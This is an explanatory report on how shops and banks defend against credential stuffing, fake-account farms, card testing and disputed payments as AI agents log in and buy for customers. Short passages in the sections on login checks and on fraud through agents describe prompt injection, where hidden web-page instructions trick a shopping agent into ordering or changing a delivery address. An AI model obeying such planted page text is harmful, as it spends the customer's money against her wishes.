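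Other customers argue that the EU Data Act entitles them to the data from their watches. According to the explanation they quote, the law doesn't require a particular technical format, so Garmin might be able to comply without offering an API. But an occasional download would do little for someone who wants an assistant to comment on each morning's run.

The change stopped this kind of access only until another developer released garth-ng, which restores compatibility with Garmin's login. Customers who use it still give their main password to outside software, so Garmin has gone through a dispute without removing the underlying risk.

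### Checking for leaked passwords

A shop can make stolen passwords less useful by refusing any that have already leaked. It can check a password without sharing it by using the breach-notification service Have I Been Pwned. The shop converts the password into a scrambled code called a hash and sends the service only the hash's first five characters. The service returns all the leaked hashes that start with those characters, and the shop looks for a match itself.

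This method flags a password even if it leaked from someone else's account. *Protecting accounts from credential stuffing with password breach alerting* (Thomas, Pullman and colleagues, 2019) instead describes a check for the exact username and password pair. The check is meant to hide each query among more than 50,000 possible pairs, and it makes each query slow to compute so that attackers can't use the service to test their lists quickly.

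Nearly 670,000 people installed the check as a Chrome extension. Over four weeks in early 2019, it found leaked pairs in 1.5 percent of 21 million logins. The rate was 0.2 to 0.3 percent on financial and government sites and 3.6 to 6.3 percent on video streaming and adult sites. Users chose a new password after 26 percent of the warnings. Wright and Mooney (2020) report in *Protecting Accounts from Credential Stuffing* that Google decided to build the check into Chrome.

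A shop could get a much higher response by requiring a new password before the next login. Checking passwords against lists of stolen ones works equally well whether a person or an agent enters the password, so it doesn't penalise automation. It can't detect a recently stolen password that isn't on any list yet.

### Passkeys

A passkey replaces the password. When a customer creates one, her device or password manager generates two linked cryptographic keys, one public and one private, and gives the shop only the public one. At each login, the shop sends a random number. She unlocks her private key with a fingerprint, face scan or PIN, and the device uses that key to sign the number. The shop checks the signature with the public key.

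An attacker who steals the shop's database gets only public keys, which can't be used to log in anywhere. A fake login page doesn't work either, because the browser will use the customer's key only on the website it was created for. Credential stuffing therefore fails, as long as the shop also stops accepting the customer's old password. Many sites keep passwords as a backup, however, and attackers can still log in with those.

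Passkeys may be inconvenient for people who use agents. A local agent can wait while its user unlocks the key, then continue in the same browser. A cloud agent runs on another computer and normally has no access to the key, so its user has to approve the login some other way. If a company switches to passkeys, a library like Garth, which asks for a password, would stop working. Unless the company offers another form of access, its customers may give their agents an entire logged-in browser session instead.

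### Access tokens with limits

An access token lets a customer give an agent limited access to her account without sharing her password. Under OAuth, the usual standard, the agent's provider sends her to the shop's login page. The shop shows her what the agent is asking to do, and if she agrees, it gives the agent a token. The customer can cancel the token later without changing her password.

In the kettle example, the token might let the agent read past orders and fill a basket for the next hour, but not change the delivery address. The shop can also limit requests per token instead of per IP address, so the 200 customers sharing an IP address no longer use up each other's allowance. If one agent misbehaves, the shop can block it without blocking the others.

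Companies already do this with the kind of data Garmin's customers wanted. Google instructs developers whose apps use Fitbit data to send users through Google's login, save the new credentials and cancel the old Fitbit tokens.

A token can still do a lot of harm if it gives too much access for too long. Garth's saved tokens last for about a year. Verizon describes a recent campaign in which attackers stole OAuth tokens from Salesloft Drift, an add-on for the business software Salesforce, and used them to take Salesforce customers' data. Short lifetimes and narrow permissions limit the damage, but the customer then has to approve access more often.

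Tokens also require the company to build and maintain an API, and some companies don't want to offer one to outside agents. Amazon's dispute with Perplexity arose even though Amazon had the technology to do so. If a small shop has no API, customers' agents will keep using its web pages.

### Extra checks when the risk is high

Some attackers will get in whatever a shop does at login. HUMAN Security's *2026 State of AI Traffic and Cyberthreat Benchmark* (2026) reports that account compromise after login more than quadrupled, with an average of 402,000 attempts per organisation. Pogorelec reports Cequence's advice to reserve extra checks for payments, new payees and changes to who controls the account. An agent could then look up an order without interruption, but would need its user's approval to change the email address used for password resets.

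These checks interrupt far fewer people than a check at every login. If one in 50 of the kitchen shop's 9,800 daily legitimate visits included a risky change, the shop would ask for confirmation 196 times a day.

A code sent by text message is weak confirmation when an agent is involved. Garth's users typed their codes into the library, and the telecom carrier's agent also completed multi-factor authentication. The code shows that someone had access to the phone, but the customer may not know what she is approving. It would be safer for the shop to send her phone a message stating the change, such as a new delivery address, and asking her to approve or refuse it there. If a web page has tricked her agent into sending the kettle to a stranger, she then has a chance to notice before the shop ships it.

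## Stopping the mass creation of accounts

Banning an attacker's account does little good if an account farm can supply another for a few cents. Agents can take over much of a farm's labour, especially making accounts look as though real people have been using them. But they don't make phone numbers cheaper, and when a site requires one, it is usually the farm's biggest expense.

Fake accounts are useful partly because many companies reward new customers. HUMAN Security lists abusing sign-up offers, placing fraudulent orders and posting fake reviews among their uses. *Scammers rebuild fake shopping sites within hours of a takedown* (Pogorelec, 2026) adds testing stolen payment cards.

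### What a fake account costs

To open an account, a farm may need an email address, a phone number that can receive a code, a network address the site doesn't distrust, and an answer to a CAPTCHA. Someone then has to add a picture and enough activity to make the account look real. The site will ban some accounts anyway, so the farm has to spread its costs over those that survive:

cost per usable account = (email + phone + address + challenge + upkeep) ÷ share of accounts that survive

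Slides from *Dialing Back Phone Verified Account Abuse*, a 2014 study of fake Google accounts by Thomas, Iatskiv and colleagues, list prices for everything except upkeep.

| Input | Price in 2014 | Cost per account |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | $5 per 1,000 | $0.005 |
| Text message code | About $0.20 each | $0.20 |
| Network address | $250 a month for at least 15,000 | $0.017 |
| CAPTCHA | $0.70 per 1,000 | $0.001 |
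| Total | | About $0.22 |

The phone code makes up about 90 percent of the total cost. Within a month, Google disabled 68 percent of the accounts the researchers bought, so each surviving account would have cost 69 cents.

Upkeep is worth paying for if it saves enough accounts. Suppose, purely for illustration, that giving each account a plausible history doubles the survival rate, and that this work costs 50 cents per account when a person does it and 10 cents when an agent does.

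| Who does the upkeep | Cost per account opened | Survival rate | Cost per surviving account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0.22 | 32% | $0.69 |
| A person | $0.72 | 64% | $1.13 |
| An agent | $0.32 | 64% | $0.50 |

Upkeep lowers the cost of each surviving account at the agent's price, but at the person's price the farm would do better to skip it and accept more bans, unless buyers paid extra for accounts with a history. The formula slightly overstates the cost of upkeep, because a farm stops looking after an account once the site bans it.

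### Twitter accounts for four cents

For *Trafficking Fraudulent Accounts* (2013), Thomas, McCoy and colleagues bought 121,027 fake Twitter accounts from 27 merchants over ten months, with Twitter's permission. The median price was four cents per account. Most orders were for 1,000 accounts, and the merchants filled 70 percent of orders within a day.

Twitter's sign-up checks raised the price of accounts, but accounts remained plentiful. Those with a confirmed email address cost an average of $47 per 1,000, compared with $30 for those without one. The merchants who sold them had registered 79 percent of the accounts from different network addresses, and the best-equipped seller had about 22,000 addresses available on a single day. When Twitter required a CAPTCHA, 92 percent of the merchants' attempts failed, but they could keep trying.

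Twitter mostly looked for spam, so it had little reason to suspect an account that hadn't posted anything. It suspended only 8 percent of the dormant accounts that researchers bought. Merchants typically kept an account for 31 days before selling it, and one sold accounts that were nearly a year old. Merchants advertised age as an advantage because Twitter needed stronger evidence before it would ban an older account.

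### Free phone numbers and fake Google accounts

Phone verification raised prices much more. Merchants in the Twitter study also advertised Facebook accounts for about 10 cents without a verified phone number and between 45 cents and $1.50 with one.

This advantage disappears if farms can get phone numbers for free. *Dialing back abuse on phone verified accounts* (Thomas et al., 2014) describes how merchants exploited free internet phone services to open Google accounts. At one point, a single solved CAPTCHA could lead to 25 accounts. The market price of a phone-verified account fell by 30 to 40 percent.

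Google then blocked some internet phone numbers and limited others to one account each, and prices returned to their earlier level. When the researchers bought another batch, the most heavily abused carrier supplied 12 percent of the phone numbers, down from 80 percent, although merchants had found a few new services. Thomas and colleagues suggest that companies watch the black-market price of their accounts, because a sudden drop may be the earliest sign that a defence has failed.

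### Storm-1152

Email confirmation relies on another company's sign-up checks. A group in Vietnam that Microsoft calls Storm-1152 created about 750 million fake Microsoft accounts for sale, according to Microsoft's *Disrupting the gateway services to cybercrime*. The group also sold solved CAPTCHAs.

In March 2023, a flood of free-trial sign-ups from fake Outlook and Hotmail accounts caused outages at one of Microsoft's large customers. Microsoft's *Bold action against fraud* says the customer responded by blocking all new sign-ups from Outlook and Hotmail addresses. The block must also have turned away many honest people who used those email services.

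Microsoft obtained a court order in December 2023 and seized the group's websites. Sign-up traffic fell by about 60 percent, close to the share Microsoft had been identifying as abusive. The group later returned with a new CAPTCHA-solving site, and Microsoft sued again in July 2024. Legal action can evidently reduce the supply of fake accounts, but a group that keeps its staff and software can rebuild.

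### What phone verification costs now

The Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index tracks the price of receiving a verification text for more than 500 online platforms. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025:

| Country of the phone number | Average price |
|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 |
| Australia | $3.24 |
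| United States | $0.26 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 |
| Russia | $0.08 |

Prices also vary by platform, with global averages of 8 cents for Shopify, 12 cents for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, called the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Star's *Key barrier to online fraud can be bypassed for pennies, say researchers* (2025). They are trivial for someone who expects to make $5 from a sign-up bonus, but 26 cents per account would still make many kinds of spam unprofitable.

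Each of these prices buys only a text message, which doesn't always get an account verified, although the university sometimes describes them as prices for fake accounts. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21 percent of the time with one large provider and more than 90 percent with another. If both charged 26 cents per attempt, a successful verification would cost $1.24 from the less reliable provider and at most 29 cents from the other. Much of the difference came from the kind of phone number. Platforms can often recognise virtual numbers that companies buy in bulk, while a number on an ordinary SIM card looks like any other customer's.

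HUMAN Security publishes much higher account prices from one dark web marketplace. Accounts at one cryptocurrency exchange sold for up to $4,500 in 2026, up from less than $500 a year earlier, while the price of one hotel chain's loyalty accounts fell from $201 to $40.50. But the company is mostly describing hacked accounts, which can hold someone's money or loyalty points. Their prices are better evidence of defences against account theft than of defences at sign-up.

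### Which costs agents reduce

Agents probably do little to help an account farm fill in forms at a single website, because a short script works as well there as it does on a login page. Merchants were already delivering 1,000 accounts a day in 2012. An agent is more useful when a farm wants accounts at hundreds of websites with different forms, or when a site changes its form often.

That flexibility could also let a farm use each phone number on more sites. Anton Dek, who co-led the Cambridge research, says one SIM card can serve hundreds of platforms. A farm that uses an agent to register at many small sites could spread the card's price over more accounts.

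The larger saving is probably in upkeep. A language model can write a profile, vary the wording of posts and reply to other people at any hour. *Flirty OnlyFans promoters on X may be using AI to appear human* (Arntz, 2026) describes accounts whose personalised replies and voice notes make it hard to tell whether a person is behind them. The University of Cambridge mentions an earlier study that found 1,140 accounts on X using generative AI to hold automated conversations. Simple chatbots may be enough for this work, so a farm may not need an agent that can operate a browser.

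Agents don't make network addresses or genuine identity documents cheaper. In the Moscow news agency Moskva's *AI agents can register accounts for people without their consent* (2026, in Russian), the Russian legal scholar Ruslan Rashitkhanov said that proving a live person is in front of the camera is a different task from filling in a form and uploading a photo. AI may help with some steps of such checks, but he said there wasn't enough public evidence that attackers were passing Russian services' biometric checks in bulk without human help.

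### How many fake accounts come from agents

Arkose puts fake-account attempts at 70.5 percent of registration sessions, but that figure covers all traffic, not just agents. Lagonsin reports that Arkose saw agents at registration in every industry it measured, but that doesn't show how many of them were opening fake accounts.

HUMAN Security detected an average of 1,481,738 fake accounts per customer in 2025, up 89 percent. This count covers all automation, not just AI agents, and the company presents its attack data as independent of its figures on AI traffic.

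| Year | Fake accounts detected per customer | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 217,911 | |
| 2024 | 782,202 | 259% |
| 2025 | 1,481,738 | 89% |

The fastest growth came in 2024, when HUMAN Security saw very little agent traffic, so agents can't have caused most of the rise that year. They may have contributed in 2025, but better detection or larger sign-up bonuses may have too. A few heavily targeted companies can also raise an average like this one.

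Political influence campaigns provide more direct evidence. ChinaTechNews.com's *AI agents created thousands of fake accounts* (2026) summarises a New York Times report that groups linked to Iran, China and Israel used AI agents to create social media accounts and run campaigns with limited human input. This shows that agents can create fake accounts, but thousands of accounts are far fewer than the 750 million from Storm-1152, which began operating before browser agents were widely available.

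### Delaying what new accounts can do

A website can let anyone open an account but hold back the features that attract abuse. The kitchen shop might let a new customer buy a kettle immediately, but wait until it arrives before accepting a review or giving them a £5 welcome voucher. The streaming site Twitch lets channel owners require first-time chatters to verify an email address or phone number before posting (Twitch, 2021). Twitter has applied a similar restriction to existing accounts, making suspicious ones read-only until they pass a check (TechRadar, *Twitter's latest update ups the ante in combating abusive and fake accounts*).

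Waiting periods alone are weak protection. A one-week delay would have barely affected the Twitter merchants, who typically stored accounts for a month. If the site also requires activity during that week, an agent can generate it cheaply. Requiring a completed purchase works better because the farm has to spend money as well as time, although it may use a stolen card.

Most honest newcomers would hardly notice these delays, but someone who received the kettle as a gift couldn't review it. The delays apply to everyone, but for people who use agents, they may defeat the purpose of the task they gave the agent. HUMAN Security suggests that some agents visit software companies' sites to sign up for trials. A trial that starts next week is of little use to someone who asked an agent to compare three products by this afternoon.

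### Limiting accounts per phone number or address

Many services limit how many accounts can share a phone number. Anthropic allows up to three Claude accounts per number, according to *Why do I need to verify my phone number*. In the Google study, fewer than 30 percent of the phone numbers behind fake accounts were unique, so a tighter limit would have forced farms to buy many more numbers.

A limit of one account per number would shut out some honest people, such as a couple who share a phone. Blocking internet phone numbers entirely can shut out even more. Thomas and colleagues found that 41 percent of the Google accounts verified through the most heavily abused carrier were legitimate. Google's single-use limit let some of that carrier's customers keep signing up.

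Limiting the number of accounts per network address involves a worse trade-off. In the sample that Thomas and colleagues took, if Twitter had refused the tenth account from every address, it would have restricted half of the merchants' addresses but also 27 percent of the addresses behind legitimate accounts. Some of those legitimate addresses probably belonged to mobile networks, so the number of people affected could have been very large.

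Cloud agents make this problem worse because their users share IP addresses, but those users could still pass a limit on accounts per phone number. The agent would have to wait for its user to supply the verification code or be able to read the user's messages, which is a lot of access to give a program just to create an account.

### Finding accounts made together

A farm can avoid individual limits and still leave similarities among its accounts. Thomas and colleagues used these to find fake Twitter accounts that hadn't yet sent any spam:

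1. They reduced each name, username and email address to a pattern of character types, such as a capital letter followed by five small letters and a digit.
2. They checked whether the same text appeared in more than one place, such as a first name inside a username.
3. They grouped one merchant's accounts with the same patterns and email provider, and discarded groups of fewer than ten.
4. They narrowed the results using the timing of each sign-up, the software involved and the steps the visitor took.

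The researchers' method found several million suspicious accounts registered over the previous year, and Twitter disabled 95 percent of the fake accounts from the merchants in the study. Of the accounts the researchers bought immediately afterwards, 90 percent were already suspended on delivery. Two weeks later, that was true of only 54 percent of a new batch of 6,800 (Threatpost, *Researchers Put a Dent in the Twitter Underground*).

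The researchers had expected merchants to adapt and designed the method for old registrations. Name patterns are probably even less useful now that a language model can invent thousands of varied names and biographies. Shared phone numbers and network addresses are harder to disguise because a farm has to pay for replacements.

Honest new users can also resemble one another. Thirty employees might register from one office on the same morning, all with usernames in their company's standard format. Customers of a cloud agent may share a browser fingerprint, a network address and a way of filling in forms. Lagonsin reports that 96.8 percent of sessions from an agent called Instinct looked medium or high risk because it used techniques common among attackers, yet Arkose linked none of those sessions to an attack. A shop that banned every group of similar accounts could mistake an agent's customers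 for an account farm. Asking each account for separate confirmation would let those customers continue.

### Taking a deposit

A refundable deposit charges farms much more than honest customers, because farms lose more accounts. Suppose the shop takes $1 at sign-up and returns it after 30 days unless it has banned the account. At the survival rate in the Google study, a farm would lose 68 deposits for every 100 accounts it opened. Its cost per surviving account would rise from 69 cents to:

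($0.22 + $0.68) ÷ 0.32 = $2.81

If the shop mistakenly banned 1 percent of honest newcomers and kept their deposits, the average loss across all honest newcomers would be one cent. The bigger problem is that everyone would need a way to pay, even to ask a question on the forum. Some people don't have a card, and others wouldn't trust an unfamiliar shop with theirs. A deposit also gives thieves a new place to test stolen cards, and losing deposits wouldn't deter an account farm that paid with those cards.

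People who sign up through an agent would have to let it pay the deposit. An agent that followed OpenAI's advice to ask first would stop at that step until its user replied.

### Verifying identity

Identity checks can make it far more expensive to create accounts in bulk. A verification text for a Japanese number costs about 19 times as much as one for an American number. The University of Cambridge attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to the cost of SIM cards and to rules requiring photo ID, but the comparison doesn't show how much each contributes. Account farms can often avoid both by using numbers from another country, though this works less well on WhatsApp and Telegram, where other users can see which country a number comes from.

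If a website checks identity documents itself, every new user has to trust it with their documents. People without a suitable document can't join, and others may leave because they don't want to show a passport to post a product review. Someone who has an agent sign up for them must also give the agent a copy of the document, and must still complete any live camera check themselves. A personhood credential, which would show that someone is a real and unique person without revealing their name, could avoid some of this exposure.

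Matching a name to a real person isn't enough, because that person may not know the account exists. The report from Moskva mentions an American woman who discovered that someone had opened a payment account using her details. A fraudster used the account to cheat a buyer on Facebook out of $1,000, and the police arrested the woman.

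## Screening purchases and payments for fraud

A customer with a genuine account may still pay with a stolen card, so the kitchen shop checks each order again at checkout. Its software estimates the probability of fraud, and the shop uses that estimate to accept or refuse the order. Agents make the estimate less informative because they replace much of the buyer's behaviour with their own.

### How a shop scores an order

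Fraud software learns from past orders. The shop marks those that cardholders later disputed, and a statistical model finds the traits that were more common among them. For each new order, the model combines these traits into one estimated probability of fraud, *p*. They usually include:

- **Device:** whether the customer has ordered from it before
- **Location:** whether the network address is near the billing and delivery addresses
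- **Speed:** how quickly the buyer fills in the form, and how many cards the same source has tried recently
- **Browsing path:** whether the buyer compares products or goes straight to one that is easy to resell
- **Purchase history:** whether the order resembles the account's earlier ones
- **Card data:** whether the security code and billing address match the bank's records

Suppose 100 of every 10,000 orders are fraudulent. Buyers paste in the delivery address in 40 of those 100 orders and in 99 of the 9,900 honest ones. An order with a pasted address then has about a 29 percent chance (40 in 139) of being fraudulent. The model does the same kind of calculation with dozens of traits at once.

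### When to refuse an order

The shop should refuse an order when it expects to lose money by accepting it. Say it sells a coffee machine for $110 that cost it $90. If the order is good, the shop's profit, *m*, is $20. If the card is stolen, the shop has to give back the $110. It loses the machine and perhaps a $10 fee, so its loss, *L*, is $100. The expected profit from accepting is:

(1 − p) × m − p × L

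This is negative when:

p > m ÷ (m + L)

With *m* = 20 and *L* = 100, the threshold is 20 ÷ 120, or 16.7 percent. The shop would therefore refuse an order with a pasted address and no evidence in its favour.

The threshold depends heavily on the product. A shop selling a $20 download that costs nothing to copy would lose only the $10 fee on a bad order, so it should accept any order with less than a 67 percent chance of fraud. The threshold also rises if honest customers don't come back after a refusal. If each of these customers would have brought the kitchen shop another $30 in future profit, refusing a good order costs $50 instead of $20, and the threshold becomes 33 percent.

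### What an agent changes

Some evidence about the buyer disappears when an agent places the order, and some doesn't.

| Evidence | Cloud agent | Local agent |
|---|---|---|
| Device | The provider's machine | The customer's own |
| Location | Often unrelated to the customer | The customer's own connection |
| Typing and hesitation | The agent's | The agent's |
| Browsing path | The agent's | The agent's, unless the customer chose the product |
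| Purchase history | Unchanged if the agent uses the customer's account | Unchanged if the agent uses the customer's account |
| Card data | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Digital Transactions' *AI Agents Are in Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2026), a commentary on bank fraud, points out that banks built their controls assuming a human is behind every session. Shops' fraud models make the same assumption, which can lead them to block legitimate purchases or approve fraudulent ones.

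Suppose one in ten of the shop's honest orders starts coming from agents that always paste the address. Until the shop retrains its model, it refuses all 990 of these orders and loses $19,800 in profit. The new training data includes about 1,079 honest orders with pasted addresses and 40 fraudulent ones, so the retrained model estimates the chance of fraud for such orders at less than 4 percent. The shop then accepts the agents' orders, along with the 40 fraudulent ones it used to refuse, unless some other trait distinguishes them.

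Chargebacks911, which handles card disputes for merchants, says fraud systems already commonly decline legitimate orders from AI shopping agents. NoCash's *Merchants losing revenue as fraud systems misclassify AI shopping agents* (2026) reports that the company warned of false declines and lost revenue "at scale". Chargebacks911 benefits if merchants worry about this, but the problem it describes is a predictable result of training fraud models on orders placed by people.

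A shop that refuses agents' orders never finds out which were legitimate, so it can't learn from them. It could accept a random sample of 100 and wait to see how many cardholders dispute the charge. If 5 percent of the orders were fraudulent, the shop would make $1,400 from the test, and if 20 percent were, it would lose $400. Even that loss is a small price for a fraud model that can handle a new kind of customer, although disputes can take weeks to arrive.

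### When good and bad orders look alike

At worst, the model can't distinguish honest agent orders from fraudulent ones and gives them all about the same score. The threshold then can't separate them, so the shop accepts or refuses nearly all of them, depending on how common fraud is. The table shows the result for 1,000 orders of the coffee machine. The last column assumes the shop instead spends $2 per order asking the cardholder to approve the purchase, and that this always reveals fraud.

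| Fraudulent orders | Decision based on the score | Profit | Profit if cardholders confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | Accept all | $14,000 | $17,000 |
| 16% | Accept all | $800 | $14,800 |
| 20% | Refuse all | $0 | $14,000 |

A small increase in fraud, from 16 to 20 percent, would be enough to shut out 800 honest customers. Asking for confirmation avoids this. It costs the shop $2, which is worth spending on any order with an estimated probability of fraud between 2 and 90 percent. Below 2 percent, the expected loss from fraud is less than $2. Above 90 percent, the expected profit from the few honest orders is less than $2.

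The approval request has to go to the cardholder through her bank, because a thief who opened his own account at the shop would approve a message sent to his phone. Shops can already ask for this through 3-D Secure, a system in which the card's bank checks with the cardholder, often in its app. But the check interrupts a customer who wanted the agent to shop unattended, and some people will miss the message or abandon the purchase.

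Merchants can still use card data and purchase history to tell agents' orders apart. A customer's agent that reorders her usual coffee filters for delivery to her usual address is easy to distinguish from a thief's agent that sends an expensive machine to a new address. Orders from new customers who check out as guests are the hardest to screen, because the merchant has no purchase history for them.

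Companies that check for fraud at only one point have less of this evidence. American Banker's *As agentic commerce grows, risks abound* describes a survey by the security company Darwinium in which 51 percent of organisations said they could stop fraud at a few checkpoints and 12 percent at only one. Half used five or six different vendors, so the data one tool collects at login may never reach the tool that scores the payment.

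### Card testing

Thieves often buy stolen card numbers in bulk without knowing which still work. In card testing, also called carding, they find out by trying the cards at a shop, often with small purchases. They then use or sell the working cards elsewhere. The shop may have to pay a processing fee for each attempt and refund the purchases that went through.

HUMAN Security reports that the volume of card testing has risen 250 percent since 2022. According to company figures published by PPC Land, the number of checkout interactions that HUMAN Security blocked rose by more than 20 percent in 2025. The company counted over 80,000 distinct threat profiles attempting card testing that year, and retail received 71.75 percent of the attacks. The share aimed at technology and software companies has tripled since 2022.

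However, card testing remained a low and stable percentage of checkout traffic. Much of the increase in volume may therefore have come from HUMAN Security protecting more checkouts, with little change in the risk at each one. The figures also cover all automation, so they don't show how much card testing involved AI agents.

HUMAN Security also found that the rates of benign and malicious automation across all its traffic differed by half of one percent. This figure compares how common the two are, not how similar they look, so it doesn't support the company's reading of it as a sign that behaviour no longer reveals intent. It does suggest that a visitor known only to be automated is about as likely to be malicious as benign. A shop shouldn't use that probability to set its threshold for orders, because much of the malicious automation is scraping and never reaches a checkout.

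### Fraud through agents so far

In the clearest documented case, HUMAN Security's researchers saw someone use an AI browser agent to try to add cards 11 times and to pay 6 times over two sessions. When the cards failed, the agent tried to redeem loyalty points instead, PPC Land reports. This was mostly card testing, an old method, and 17 attempts is very few for it. A shop that locked payments after three failed cards would have interrupted it early. The switch to loyalty points is more worrying, because a simple script would need instructions for it in advance, and a shop that watches only card payments might miss it.

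Agents can also lead buyers to fraudulent sellers. The Green Sheet (2026), a payments industry magazine, reports that the British scam-detection service Ask Silver found fraudulent sites impersonating established retailers among ChatGPT's shopping recommendations. Fraud screening at the real retailer can't help because the order never reaches it. The finding covers only what ChatGPT recommended, not how much money anyone lost.

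A third possibility is prompt injection, in which hidden instructions on a web page mislead a customer's agent. The resulting order would look legitimate in nearly every way, and an unfamiliar delivery address might be the only warning. Researchers have described in detail how such an attack could work, but these descriptions don't measure losses.

Other widely quoted figures measure interest or expectations. Visa's *Agentic Commerce Threat Landscape* (2025) reports that dark web posts mentioning "AI Agent" rose more than 450 percent in six months. Talk of AI agents grew everywhere in 2025, so these mentions would probably have risen even if few criminals had used an agent for fraud. Mastercard's *The race for intent, consent* (2026) reports that a majority of financial institutions expect fraud to rise significantly as agents do more of the buying. These institutions can see how weak their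 current checks are and may be right, but this is still a forecast.

### Who pays when an agent buys the wrong thing

A cardholder who doesn't recognise a payment can ask her bank to reverse it. The process is called a chargeback:

1. The customer disputes the payment with the bank that issued her card.
2. The bank refunds her and claims the money from the shop's bank.
3. The shop's bank takes the money from the shop, usually with a fee.
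4. The shop can accept the loss or send evidence that the cardholder authorised the payment.

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) that the merchant bears the loss unless it can produce enough evidence that the payment was authorised. The firm asks how a merchant could do this when an agent made the payment, and expects merchants without an accepted form of proof to keep using fraud controls that block agents. If the cardholder approved the payment through 3-D Secure, the card networks' rules usually make the cardholder's bank bear the fraud loss instead of the merchant.

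These rules work reasonably well when a thief's agent uses a stolen card, because the cardholder clearly didn't authorise anything. They fit other mistakes much less well:

| What happened | Did the customer authorise it? | Who probably pays |
|---|---|---|
| A thief's agent used her card | No | The shop, unless it can prove authentication |
| Her agent chose a kettle she dislikes | Yes | The customer, unless she can return it |
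| Her agent spent £60 after she set a limit of £40 | Only up to £40 | Unclear |
| A web page tricked her agent into ordering | She authorised the agent, but not this order | Unclear |

Customers will be able to undo many of the cheaper mistaken purchases by returning them. In the UK, they can generally cancel an online order within 14 days of receiving it, so someone who gets the wrong kettle may lose only the postage. But the law generally doesn't let them cancel a concert ticket booked for the wrong night.

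In the United States, the Electronic Fund Transfer Act limits how much consumers can lose to unauthorised debit card payments and bank transfers. The Consumer Bankers Association, which represents retail banks, warns that agents' payments may expose gaps in the law. A customer who deliberately gave an agent the power to pay may struggle to show that a payment it made was unauthorised.

*Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reports that major US banks have begun telling customers they could be financially responsible for their agents' mistakes. Regulators are reportedly examining whether such policies are unfair (PYMNTS, *Regulators Take Closer Look at Banks’ Agentic AI Policies*, 2026). A customer can't inspect the model behind her agent or test it on thousands of shops, so she is poorly placed to prevent its mistakes. But her bank didn't choose the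 agent, and the shop may have delivered exactly what the agent ordered.

British retailers share this uncertainty. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* surveyed 100 senior finance and risk managers at online retailers. Most were preparing for agents, but far fewer felt they had the standards or guidance they needed.

### The warning from six banks

On 22 September 2026, NatWest, Bank of America, ING, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia and New Zealand's ASB Bank published principles for AI shopping agents. The banks wanted to make such shopping possible, but warned that customer protection rules and industry standards weren't keeping up. "Consumers are unclear if AI will act in their interests," they wrote, as quoted in The Express Tribune's *Int'l banks warn AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks* (2026). Customers worried that an agent would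 buy the wrong thing, spend too much or lose their money to a scam, and didn't know who would help them if that happened.

The banks singled out two practices. Some agents ask for a customer's card details and type them into websites, so the agent handles a card number that also works elsewhere. Agents may also steer customers towards payment methods with weaker protections. Both concerns are reasonable, though banks that issue cards also have a commercial interest in the second.

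They planned to ask policymakers to require disclosure whenever an agent takes part in a transaction, along with more openness about how agents make decisions and better protection of customers' data. They also wanted customers and merchants to be free to choose among services that work together. Disclosure would help shops because they could compare an agent's order with other agents' orders instead of people's. But a thief using an agent has no reason to disclose it, so an order without a disclosure could still come from an agent.

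The banks also want an auditable record of each purchase. According to PYMNTS's *Banks Call for Audit Trail From AI Shopping Instructions to Payment Outcome* (2026), the record would include what the customer asked for, what authority she gave the agent, and what happened before and after the payment. Such a record could settle the case of the £60 kettle by showing whether the customer had set a limit of £40.

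### Buying a kettle through Mastercard Agent Pay

Card networks are building payment schemes that could supply this record. Mastercard's scheme, Agent Pay, can work with a related system called Verifiable Intent, which documents what the customer allowed. For the kettle, the two would work roughly like this:

1. The customer connects her card to an agent that Mastercard has approved.
2. She asks for a steel kettle and sets a limit of £40. Verifiable Intent keeps a record of her permission that others can check.
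3. The agent visits the shop and signs its request using Web Bot Auth. The company that delivers the shop's web pages checks the signature.
4. The agent fills in the shop's usual checkout form. In place of her card details, it enters a temporary code that fits the standard card fields.
5. The payment goes through the card network, and her bank approves or refuses it.
6. If she later disputes the purchase, the bank and the shop can check it against the record.

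Mastercard says shops can accept these payments without writing new software, because the signature check happens before the request reaches them and the payment code fits their existing form. That would matter a lot to a small kitchen shop with no developers. The payment code also addresses the banks' worry about agents typing card numbers into websites.

According to Mastercard, Verifiable Intent uses selective disclosure, which lets each party check only the details it needs. A shop might confirm that an order is within the customer's limit without learning the limit itself. If a dishonest seller knew the limit was £40, it could charge £39.99 for a £25 kettle.

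The record is less useful when the customer's instructions are vague. If a customer asks for "a nice kettle" and finds the one the agent bought ugly, the record will still show that the agent followed its instructions. PYMNTS's *Card Networks Use Trust and Identity to Build Agentic Commerce* quotes a request for "a pair of shoes or this gift for my wife" within a price range at a named merchant. The price and merchant are easy to check against the record later, but whether the shoes were a sensible choice is not.

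### How the three schemes compare

Visa replaces the customer's card details with a token that only one authorised agent can use. The customer can approve payments with a passkey. Visa also vets the companies that run agents. Its Trusted Agent Protocol lets a shop verify an agent's signature and receive information about the customer and what she intends to buy.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) relies on signed mandates, which are digital records of what the user has authorised. Its website describes it as an open standard that should let any compliant agent buy from any compliant merchant. This could prevent a few payment companies from deciding which agents may shop. But an agent that complies with the standard can still act for a thief, so a shop would need some other way to decide which operators to trust.

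| Scheme | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mastercard Agent Pay with Verifiable Intent | Mastercard approved the agent, and the customer gave a recorded permission | Whether the purchase was what she meant |
| Visa's tokens and Trusted Agent Protocol | Visa vetted the operator, and this agent may use this card | Whether the agent understood her request |
| Google's AP2 | The user signed a mandate for the agent | Whether the agent's operator is trustworthy |

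Identity comes first, since a permission is useless if nobody knows who gave it. An opinion piece in American Banker argues that the industry should concentrate on identity because "Everything else depends on it." But confirming identity won't settle many disputes over wrong purchases, because everyone will agree on who the customer and the agent were and disagree only about what the customer asked for.

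None of these proofs would protect a customer whose agent pays a fake shop. The Green Sheet points out that most major protocols verify buyers but do far less to check sellers. PayPal, for example, automatically enrolled millions of its merchants to accept purchases through AI services, treating their PayPal membership as a sign of legitimacy.

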